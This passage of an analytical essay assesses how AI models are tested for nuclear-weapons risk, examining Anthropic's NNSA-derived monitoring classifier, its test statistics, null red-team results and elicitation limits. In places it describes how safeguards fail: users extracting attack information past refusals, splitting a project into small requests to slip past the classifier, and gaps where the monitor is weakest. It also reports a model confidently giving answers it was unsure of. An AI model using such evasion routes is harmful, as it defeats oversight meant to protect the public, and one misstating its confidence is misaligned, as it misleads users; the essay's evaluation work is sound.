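A proxy evaluation can be useful without containing secrets. Suppose many models are scored on both a secret test, run by cleared experts, and a public one. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests is 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/*π*. This is 67 per cent for a correlation of 0.5, not much better than a coin toss, and 86 per cent for a correlation of 0.9.

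There are reasons to expect a fairly high correlation between scores on public and classified tests. A model that is good at physics, calculation and combining sources will tend to do well on both, and the Nth Country physicists made substantial progress with those skills alone. But public tests reward remembering published facts, while classified tests may depend more on working out unpublished ones. Public tests also eventually stop distinguishing between models. On OpenAI's 87 expert questions, o1 scored about the same as the earlier o1-preview, either because it knew no more about the subject or because the questions could no longer detect the difference.

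Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of practical help. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* makes this criticism of the biology testing for o1-preview, which OpenAI released before finishing a hands-on laboratory test, citing three multiple-choice tests instead. OpenAI could at least run the laboratory test in biology, but nobody is going to run an open trial in which volunteers build part of a nuclear weapon.

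Even a public test that ranked models perfectly would not show which ones are dangerous, because all of them could be far below the level that matters, or all above it. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 rules that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that a high score does not prove a model has reached it. Ruling it out works best for weak models, since a model that cannot do undergraduate nuclear engineering is very unlikely to solve a weapons designer's problems. The tests offer little reassurance about models that do well on the public questions.

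Cleared experts could supply the missing reference point without publishing secrets. They could run a few models on both the public and the classified tests, then tell companies what public score should cause concern. That score would need updating as models changed, particularly if developers began training on the public questions. The NNSA has not announced such a comparison. Until it publishes one, the fourth premise is neither proven nor refuted, and I think the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to rely on a public score alone.

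### Who can make which measurements

Some of the most useful measurements don't depend on classified information. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests and how easily a determined user gets round the refusals. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got usable attack information out of four popular AI platforms in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Their scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, not nuclear weapons. Livermore has helped build a testing platform where utilities and other energy organisations can upload a model and measure how vulnerable it is to manipulation and to leaking information. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes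 the platform as open to companies as well as laboratories.

People without clearances can also identify most wrongful refusals. Nuclear engineers, doctors and students can report when a model refuses them for no good reason. Anthropic's staff discovered on their own that the company's nuclear monitoring had flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Cleared experts are needed for borderline cases, where a question looks innocent but a full answer might not be.

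Measuring how much a model helps a novice is more complicated. The usual method is to give the model to only some of the volunteers and compare the results, as Anthropic did in its biology experiment. A nuclear version would need cleared volunteers, as the Nth Country Experiment did, because their plans might contain Restricted Data. Researchers could instead set an unclassified task of similar difficulty, such as designing the shielding for a hospital's radiation source. That would measure how much a model helps a beginner with nuclear engineering in general, but only cleared experts could grade a real weapons plan.

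State users are even harder for a tester to imitate. A government's engineers already have secrets of their own and would ask a model about the specific problem that has stalled them, so the tester has to know what kinds of problems stall a weapons programme. This is the strongest reason for classified testing, because states are probably the users a model could help most.

Only cleared experts can check a model's answers on classified details or decide whether a collection of public facts has become sensitive. Testing how much a model would help a state's engineers nearly requires them too.

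| Measuring task | People without clearances | Cleared experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness on public facts | Can do it with reference works | Not needed |
| Correctness on secret points | Can reject some wrong answers but not confirm right ones | Needed |
| Sensitivity of a compilation | Can suspect a problem | Needed, because the decision depends on secret guides and official authority |
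| Refusal and resistance to misuse | Can do most of it | Needed if the prompts contain secrets |
| Wrongful refusals | Can do most of it | Useful for borderline cases |
| Help to a novice | Can measure it on unclassified tasks | Needed to mark real weapons plans |
| Help to a state's engineers | Can test general engineering help | Needed for realistic problems |

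## The classifier built from an unclassified list

Cleared experts are the best judges of a dangerous answer, but they cannot read everything that people ask Claude. Anthropic's engineers can build software that reads the conversations, but they cannot legally see most of what the experts know. To get around both limits, Anthropic built a classifier from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had written and could lawfully share. The classifier, announced in August 2025, is an AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and benign.

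### From red teaming to a working tool

By Anthropic's account, the work went in five steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that work, the NNSA put together a set of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to have it.
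3. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic (artificially written) test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels and gave feedback. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The list gives Anthropic the experts' conclusions without their reasons, much as the police can tell a bank which kinds of payment to report without describing any investigation. The list also avoids much of the trouble with the Energy Department's no-comment policy, because an expert who calls a conversation "concerning" is describing what the user seems to want without saying whether the model's answer was correct.

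Anthropic did not explain how the third step worked. One common method is to give a language model written criteria and ask it to judge each conversation against them. Another is to train a smaller model on many labelled examples so that it can label new ones. Either way, the classifier is separate from the model that answers the user, so a wording that gets past Claude's refusal training may still set off the classifier.

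### Why the two sides used invented conversations

Anthropic would not hand its users' conversations to the NNSA, a national security agency, and the NNSA could not give the company classified examples of dangerous exchanges. This ruled out the obvious test, which was to have nuclear experts label real conversations and compare their labels with the classifier's.

The synthetic prompts contained neither kind of protected data. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate the rest. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 in total and that the company generated them to protect users' privacy.

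But the NNSA's list also shaped the classifier, and the NNSA supplied the model for the test questions and checked the labels. The test therefore measured how well the classifier applied the list, and could not reveal kinds of dangerous conversation that the list had left out.

Anthropic also did not say whether its published scores came from prompts that the classifier's builders had never seen. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, but Anthropic mentions using them only for testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores overstate the classifier's accuracy. Repeated rounds of testing and feedback could also inflate the scores, though less, because each round fits the classifier more closely to the prompts.

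Secrecy may also have kept the test easy. If an expert labelled two prompts that differed in a single detail, calling one concerning and the other benign, anyone who saw both labels would learn that the detail mattered. A few hundred such pairs would start to reveal the boundary the NNSA wants to hide, and the set might become classified under the rule on compilation. The agency therefore had a reason to prefer clear-cut cases. This explanation is an inference, but Anthropic wrote that its synthetic data contained clear examples and that real conversations often fall into grey areas.

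### What the test scores imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. The company did not say how many prompts were of each kind, but this can be worked out from the percentages.

With no false alarms, every mistake was a missed concerning prompt. Mistakes made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the concerning ones, so the concerning share was 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73 per cent. For a set of 300, that gives roughly the following:

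| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| All prompts | 208 | 92 | 300 |

The real set had slightly more than 300 prompts. The smallest size above 300 that fits the rounded percentages is 312 prompts, of which the classifier missed 12. Using these figures would not change the conclusions below.

Both news stories repeated the 96 per cent accuracy figure, but it is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been 73 per cent accurate on this set. In real traffic, where almost all conversations are harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would be far more than 99 per cent accurate while missing every harmful conversation.

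The detection rate is more informative. Eleven misses in 219 would put the true miss rate between about 3 and 9 per cent if the prompts were a random sample of dangerous conversations, but they were not. A government engineer trying to avoid notice would write differently from a company employee composing an example of a concerning question, and the engineer's messages would probably be harder to catch.

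The test provided the least evidence about false alarms, because it included only about 81 benign prompts, none of which the classifier flagged. When a test finds no errors in *n* tries, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*, which is 3.7 per cent for 81 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. This is too few prompts to support Anthropic's suggestion that the tool would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

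Axios first reported the 5.2 per cent as benign conversations that the tool had called harmful, and later corrected the story. The distinction matters because a missed conversation can let a bomb-maker go unnoticed, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or puts a student under suspicion. Neither Axios nor FedScoop quoted an assessment by the NNSA, so the company is the only source for the scores.

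### Why rare conversations are hard to find

The false alarm rate matters because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and most of them are about reactors, medicine, homework or the news.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the benign ones. It still catches 94.8 per cent of the concerning ones, as in Anthropic's test. Ten million conversations would then produce these flags:

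| | Conversations | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerning | 100 | 95 |
| Benign | 9,999,900 | about 100,000 |

At an assumed false positive rate of 1 per cent, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be real. The test results are also consistent with a rate of 3.7 per cent, at which only about 1 flag in 3,900 would be real. The true figures might be much better, since most benign conversations have nothing to do with physics and are easy for a classifier to dismiss.

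For half of the flags to be correct at this level of rarity, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 benign conversations. Showing that its false-positive rate was this low would take a test of around 300,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

Anthropic has a simpler way to estimate the classifier's false alarm rate. Nearly all of its traffic is benign, so the share of conversations that the classifier flags must be very close to that rate. The company could publish this share without revealing a nuclear secret or anyone's conversation, but did not include it in its announcement. It is much harder to measure how many concerning conversations the classifier misses in real traffic. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a reviewer would have to read around 100,000 ordinary ones to find it, and might need a security clearance to recognise it.

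### The classifier in use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on some of its traffic as an "experimental addition" to its other safeguards. The company did not disclose the percentage, but Axios called the amount limited. If the classifier covered a tenth of conversations (another invented figure), it would find at most about 9.5 per cent of the concerning ones. Someone who had ten concerning conversations would have about a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one flag, provided that Anthropic picked the conversations independently. If it picked users instead, the classifier would never check nine out of ten of them.

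The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic that it had not raised in the synthetic test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a second stage that reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about another country's bomb programme may look worrying, but a surge of similar questions when the subject is in the news looks like people following events.

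A second stage can make up for a poor first one. If the review cleared 99 out of 100 false alarms in the example above and kept every real flag, about 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 95 real flags. About 1 flag in 12 would then be real, and a small team could read all of them. But a review can also clear a real flag, and an engineer with a real weapons question might go unnoticed among the people asking about the news. Anthropic did not say how often the second stage makes either kind of mistake.

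The company's main evidence that the tool catches real attempts came by accident. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and the classifier identified them as potentially harmful. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the prompts came through the live system and were not written with the classifier in mind. But the red teamers were Anthropic employees trying to sound dangerous, and such prompts are probably the easiest for the classifier to detect. Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the classifier missed, or describe a case in which it caught an outsider seeking help with a weapon.

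The classifier estimates whether a conversation resembles those on the NNSA's list. It receives no information about what the user does afterwards, so it cannot determine whether people are using nuclear weapons knowledge from AI for nefarious purposes, although Salem described it as able to do so.

Anthropic presented the nuclear classifier as a way to monitor misuse and did not say that it blocks answers. This affects how many false alarms the company can tolerate, because a user whose conversation goes to a second review may never notice. Some of Anthropic's later classifiers intervene directly. According to the system card *Claude Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier detects certain risky subjects in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead. The company also acknowledges that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner.

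Those new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, advanced AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic may still use the nuclear tool as part of the "standard set of safeguards" that the card mentions, such as chemical and biological classifiers. It is unclear whether the tool is still running, and on how much traffic.

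### What the list leaves out

Critics object that such a list may contain only common knowledge. But even if the NNSA drew on the best secret knowledge, it would leave much of that knowledge out when writing the list for people without clearances.

The most sensitive warning signs are the hardest to put on an unclassified list. If a question is alarming only because it touches on an unpublished design problem, listing it would reveal that the problem exists. The NNSA can leave the question out, which leaves the classifier with no specific instruction to look for it, or cover it with a broader category, which causes the classifier to flag more innocent conversations. The classifier is therefore probably weakest against engineers in a state weapons programme, whose questions would depend most on such details.

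The engineers also cannot tell which mistakes are serious. The published score counts each of the 11 or so missed prompts equally, but a weapons designer might consider ten of them harmless and the other the most dangerous question in the set. The NNSA may have conveyed some of this in its feedback, but it could hardly have explained why one miss was worse than another without revealing what the questioner was trying to learn.

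The classifier works without checking whether Claude's answer was right, so it cannot measure uplift. It may flag a user who got useless information the same way it flags one who got a real design insight. That is acceptable for spotting bad intentions, but the number of flags is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic describes the indicators as signs of "nuclear weapons development". That wording may not cover dirty bombs, theft of material or sabotage of a power station, though the list is not public. A conversation about the guards at a particular reactor, for example, might contain no weapons physics.

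The list also reflects the models that the NNSA had tested by 2025. Newer models can do longer technical work, so a user might split a project into many small requests, none of which resembles a warning sign. Updating the list would require the NNSA's help, and it has been unclear since Trump's February 2026 order whether the agency still works with Anthropic. The existing classifier could keep running without the agency's help.

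### Whether other companies use it

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and that it hoped other developers would build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool.

The software may well be easy to reproduce, but the list is harder to obtain because it is controlled information from the NNSA. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Forum but did not say that this included the indicators. A competitor would probably have to arrange its own access with the agency. It would then need to adapt the classifier to its own users and repeat much of the testing. The approach also offers little protection for models with published weights, because users can run them on their own computers, beyond the reach of any monitoring.

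No other company has publicly said that it uses the classifier or one built from the NNSA's list. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's web page on nuclear risks, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, described plans for shared tests and safeguards but did not report that any member had adopted the classifier. Its only news item was the Axios story about the tool. That month, in their account of the Forum's workshops, Lackner and Kara wrote that AI developers had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because developers thought progress required access to classified information. The NNSA's list was an attempt to remove much of that obstacle.

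On 30 January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its research update on nuclear security. The update excludes weapons design, so the classifier was not an obvious subject for it. But the Forum mentioned keyword-flagging classifiers as just one possible safeguard, and described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build and deploy. Five months after Anthropic's offer, the industry does not seem to have settled on a common tool.

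Companies may be using the classifier without saying so. The Forum says it releases material on nuclear threats only after expert review, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it, and developers have little reason to advertise what they monitor. But developers publicise other safeguards, and Anthropic publicised this one, so a year without other companies announcing that they use it is modest evidence that few have adopted it. Companies also have little pressure to adopt it, since their own rules may set no threshold for nuclear risk, as with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

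## What an unpublished result can establish

Anthropic's public account of its nuclear work is that NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude and then helped the company build a classifier. *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic's August 2025 post about the classifier, does not mention whether the testers got anything dangerous out of the model. The company's continued release of new models is only weak evidence that they did not, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections after a worrying biology result and could have handled a bad nuclear result the same way.

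Outsiders have to guess the result of the classified tests before asking what it means. They might guess a null result, meaning that the testers found nothing dangerous. OpenAI published a null result for its o1 model in 2024. It believed that the released version could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that its assessment was limited by what it could test. Readers could weigh that belief against the results OpenAI published, but the NNSA has published nothing comparable.

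### Three explanations for finding nothing

A null result has three possible explanations:

- The model cannot help anyone build a weapon.
- The model can help, but the testers did not manage to draw the help out.
- The model can help, but the testers' questions missed the subject or the kind of help that is dangerous.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On certain multi-step tasks, METR found that better or worse elicitation changed the results much more than moving from one model version to another. If the same is true of nuclear questions, the NNSA's results depend more on how hard it tried to draw out the models' abilities than on which Claude models it tested.

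Asking the same question many times is a simple form of elicitation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of unusual biology questions, and the model's average score was 0.45. Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. If a model gets a question right one time in 20, asking it 30 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the right answer from 5 to 79 per cent.

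Anthropic considered the average more faithful, because an adversary could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for a novice. But a government with its own physicists could check many of the answers, so the higher figure may be more accurate for a state weapons programme.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because further training, better tools or a new way of using the model may later produce what the test did not. In one of its examples, a cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw because the testing methods did not draw out its full ability. The paper also concedes that, where the worry is misuse, testers need to consider only what people can get out of a model, not everything it might be capable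 of. This helps the NNSA, because a few persistent weapons specialists probably come closer to that limit than most users would.

Anthropic is more confident about null results. It calls most of its own tests "rule-out" evaluations, meaning that if a model misses certain targets, Anthropic can be confident it is below the dangerous level. I think this works if the target is much easier than the dangerous task and the testers made a serious effort. A model that cannot do a simplified version of a job after weeks of expert prompting is unlikely to do the real one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, recommends setting thresholds conservatively in case testers fail to bring out a model's full ability.

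The template also suggests training the model on worked examples, partly to check that it is not hiding an ability. In nuclear tests, the best examples would contain Restricted Data, so the training might put secrets into the weights. Testers would also find it hard to tell whether the training had uncovered an ability or taught it.

Better elicitation does not help if the testers ask about the wrong things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that tests for dangerous abilities rely on proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on part of a weapon-making process. Choosing suitable tasks requires extensive study of how an attack might happen. The NNSA is better placed than anyone to do this for weapon design, but outsiders don't know whether its testers also covered dirty bombs, sabotage or the long exchanges in which an engineer troubleshoots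 a failing process. A model might do badly on every design question and still be useful for troubleshooting.

### Khlaaf's argument

The best-known criticism of the NNSA's work with Anthropic comes from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She has a background in nuclear safety and once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI. Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October article for WIRED, reported her argument, which has four steps:

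1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. Claude's training data did not include nuclear secrets.
3. If the NNSA's testers found nothing, the likely reason is that Claude had nothing to give, so the result is no evidence that they probed it well.
4. A classifier built on such a result is insufficient.

The AI Now Institute, summarising the article, gives her verdict as "both a magic trick and security theater". Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them safer. Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards, such as the classifier, before models have dangerous abilities.

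The third step is the most important, and I think it is right. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a room without smoke may be working or broken. Scientists check that a test works by running it on a sample known to contain what they are looking for, called a positive control. The laboratories could give a model secret documents in an approved facility and check whether the usual probing draws dangerous answers out of it. If it does, the absence of such answers from the ordinary Claude means more. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has described such a check.

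The same step is also partly reassuring. If Claude had no secret knowledge, the null result was correct, and the models of 2024 and 2025 could not have passed any to a bomb-maker. But Khlaaf argues that the result does not show how well the same testers would do with a more capable model.

The fourth step does not follow. The classifier judges what users seem to be seeking, and NNSA specialists knew the warning signs of a weapons programme long before they tested Claude, so they could have written a useful list even if Claude had failed every question. The AI Now Institute's summary goes further and calls the classifier "moot" if Claude never had access to secrets. In that case the classifier would be useless as a barrier, but it could still identify people looking for weapons information. There are better reasons to doubt the classifier, such as the small number of harmless prompts in its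 test and the warning signs that the NNSA could not put on an unclassified list.

Anthropic's reply is a good reason to build a classifier early. Anthropic announced its classifier about 18 months after its formal partnership with the NNSA began. A company that waited until a model was dangerous could leave it unprotected for a similar period. According to the Google DeepMind paper, developers also cannot test continuously, so an ability could appear between tests.

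But the reply does not address Khlaaf's point about the quality of the probing. And if Anthropic would have built the classifier whatever the testers found, outsiders cannot infer the findings from its existence. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card that the partnership demonstrates its commitment to "rigorous third-party testing". The testing may have been rigorous, but the company has published nothing that would let a reader check.

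### Whether a model can work out what it never read

Khlaaf's second step is probably close to true, though Anthropic may be unable to confirm it. In July 2026 Anthropic described the training data for Claude Opus 5 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Its web crawler does not open pages that need a password, so the company is unlikely to have collected classified files deliberately. The data may still include leaked secrets, and Anthropic has no reliable way to filter them out because of the government's no-comment policy.

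The first step of Khlaaf's argument is only partly true. A model's knowledge does come from its training, and a model trained on secret data would be more dangerous, as Khlaaf has consistently argued. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that models trained on sensitive nuclear data would absorb potential nuclear capabilities. But her argument needs the stronger claim that a model cannot go beyond its training data. The Nth Country Experiment, in which physicists reached a credible design from public sources, is a reason to doubt that.

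Sceptics doubt that a model can reason as well as those physicists did. Allison and Herzog think this view is weakening, and cite research in which large models produced new proofs, reaction mechanisms and shortcuts in algorithms. Their argument is fair, but not all the examples apply to weapons. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas some weapons knowledge comes from experiments, and reasoning cannot replace a measurement that nobody has published. A model is therefore more likely to reconstruct secrets that follow from known physics than those the laboratories learned by testing.

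Users can also supply information missing from the training data, such as the results of a failed trial. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* lists models' ability to learn from material in the conversation as one reason testers cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Khlaaf also told Gault that language models fail at basic mathematics, which would make them poor assistants for weapons calculations. That does not describe the models of 2026. In the July system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved on its predecessor in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Its mathematics tests included that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which Anthropic would have had little reason to use if the model failed at basic mathematics.

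Her wider concern about reliability has held up better. Guerra and Khlaaf cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50 per cent on short factual questions with a single right answer. Those models date from 2024, but Anthropic found that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than the previous model and yet invents factual claims slightly more often. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, which is most harmful to users who cannot check the answer.

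### How far a null result should change an estimate

How much a pass should reassure an outsider depends on how good the test was. As an invented example, suppose the test never raises a false alarm and the outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model gives real help towards a weapon. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would give real help. A test that catches 90 per cent of those would miss 10 and pass 910 models in all, so a model that passed would have a 10 in 910 chance of giving real help, or about 1 per cent. A test that catches only 30 per cent would miss 70 and pass 970 models, so the chance would be about 7 per cent.

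If *p* is the chance before the test that a model is dangerous, and *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that the model is dangerous after a null result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

| What the outsider learns | Chance that the model gives real help |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% |
| A null result from a test that catches 90% | 1.1% |
| A null result from a test that catches 30% | 7.2% |
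| A null result from one of these tests, each equally likely | 4.3% |
| Only that a test took place and safeguards followed | 10% |

The last row is closest to the public position on Claude. If a company would make the same announcement after a good result as after a bad one, the announcement should not change anyone's estimate. In practice the estimate might change slightly, because a very alarming result would probably have led to some visible reaction.

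The weaker test also illustrates the three explanations for a pass. Suppose its questions have a 60 per cent chance of covering the dangerous subject and, when they do, the testers have a 50 per cent chance of drawing out the help. Together these give the 30 per cent. Of the 970 models that pass, 900 cannot help, 40 pass because the questions did not cover the dangerous subject, and 30 pass because the testers asked about it but did not draw out the help. Longer sessions would reduce only the last group.

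Repeating a test adds little if the testers ask similar questions each time, because they will tend to miss the same models. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous nuclear knowledge and each test catches 30 per cent of models that have it, passing three independent tests would lower the chance to about 3.7 per cent. Passing three similar tests would leave it close to 7 per cent, about the same as after one test. This is a reason not to read too much into the paragraph about the NNSA that Anthropic repeated in three system cards, even if the agency did test all three models.

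The starting estimate matters too. Someone who, like Khlaaf, thinks that current models can provide almost no help might start at 1 per cent, and a null result from the weaker test would lower that only to 0.7 per cent. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at 41 per cent after the weaker test and 9 per cent after the stronger one. Knowing how good the test was is therefore most useful to the people who worry most about nuclear misuse.

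### Facts that the NNSA could publish

Khlaaf has made a similar complaint about another Anthropic claim, concerning a security tool that the company had not released to the public. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing tools and no false-positive rate, so independent experts could not validate the claim. Another commentator in the same piece, Ajder, thought that the claims looked substantial and were not security theatre. For the nuclear tests, the NNSA and Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by publishing six facts that contain no nuclear secrets:

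- The exact model version. Developers often test one version and release another. OpenAI, for example, applied its o1 results to the whole o1 family. Anthropic admitted that a biology trial of Claude Sonnet 4 had used an earlier version that was probably less capable.
- The date of the test. Elicitation methods improve, so an old null result is worth less than a new one, and readers need to know whether the test came before the model's release.
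- The hours spent. For Claude Opus 4, consultants from Deloitte tested biological risks over three days, and a separate expert spent two days on more advanced ones. "A year of red teaming" could mean a full-time team or a few afternoons.
- The number of testers and their type of expertise. A weapons designer and a specialist in smuggling would notice different things. The agency would not have to name anyone.
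- Whether the testers used a version without refusal training. Ideally they would report results for both versions, because removing refusals does not always produce the higher score. On one virology task, the final versions of Anthropic's models did better than the "helpful-only" ones.
- The threshold for concern. On one set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic decided in advance that matching or beating experts on more than 80 per cent of them would be worrying. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17.

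Government testers have published some details of their testing before. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes. The document names the model and its release date, says that engineers, scientists and subject specialists tested it during a limited period of early access, and links to a longer technical report.

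The NNSA could also adapt *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers the model versions, the elicitation, the scores and their uncertainty, the comparison with human experts, and whether the testers set the threshold beforehand. It also calls for a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, which a nuclear version would probably have to leave out.

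The threshold is the hardest of the six to publish. A number might be harmless, but a threshold that described a problem the model must not solve would show readers which problems matter. Anthropic withholds some of its biological thresholds for similar reasons, though it shares its full assessment with its outside testers. The NNSA could at least disclose whether it had a threshold, whether it set one before testing, and whether it designed the test to show that a model was safe or that it was dangerous.

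These facts would mostly help an outsider judge the elicitation, and would reveal much less about whether the testers asked the right questions. A list of broad subjects, like the one OpenAI published for o1, would help with that. For example, if the NNSA's list had no heading for dirty bombs, readers would know that a null result did not apply to those weapons.

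## How secrecy limits the accumulation of knowledge

If the NNSA published the dates, hours and thresholds of its tests, outsiders could judge each test better. But tests improve only if the people designing the next one can learn from the last one, and secrecy makes that harder even when every tester is competent and honest.

### What accumulation requires

Scientific knowledge accumulates when other people can repeat a result, compare it with other results, correct it and build on it. For a test of an AI model, each of these has its own requirements:

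- To repeat a test, people need the questions, the method of putting them to the model, and the same version of the model.
- To compare results, they need scores on the same questions for different models or dates.
- To correct a test, someone besides its authors has to see the questions and the marking, because a mistake in the answer key will count good answers as bad. The authors also have to report failures, including questions that did not work and tests that found nothing.
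- To build on a test, they need a written method that a stranger could follow.

Testers have to keep the questions and answers in a classified test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge from the public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or correct its answer key. There is less reason to withhold other information about the test. Scores reveal almost nothing about weapons if outsiders have not seen the questions, and the same is true of the number of questions the testers threw out. The NNSA could publish scores for successive models, as Amazon does for its Nova models in chemistry, without releasing any of the questions.

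### An open trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge lacks. It examined whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers switched on. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the full process. The people who marked their samples did not know which group each came from.

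Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). By that measure the models did not help. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing human cells, at which 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

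Readers can question the trial on many grounds, nearly all of which Hong and colleagues disclosed themselves. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more skilled users might have got more help. After the trial ended, but before anyone knew which group had done better, the researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

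The next team can use all of this. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, is

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the success rates without and with help. Hong and colleagues' original expectations give 72, close to the 75 or so they planned for. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent would take about 350 people in each group. Anyone planning a second trial now knows that 75 is far too few, or that the tasks should be easier.

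Researchers could also combine a second trial with the first. On the cell-growing task, the AI group's lead was 13.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 points worse to 29 points better. If another trial of the same size got the same result, combining the two would narrow that range to between about 3 and 24 points better, which would exclude zero. Nobody can do this with a classified result if the public receives only a reassuring sentence about it.

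In Anthropic's 2025 biology experiment, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people without it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could also use Opus 4, and the gain there looks much smaller. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better written plans may not lead to better laboratory work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

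No company or agency appears to have published a nuclear counterpart to this biology trial. The closest is still the Nth Country Experiment, which had no comparison group and whose results remain partly secret. Even the biology trial was published only after an advisory board that included national security experts had considered the risks and authorised it.

### Science behind the wall

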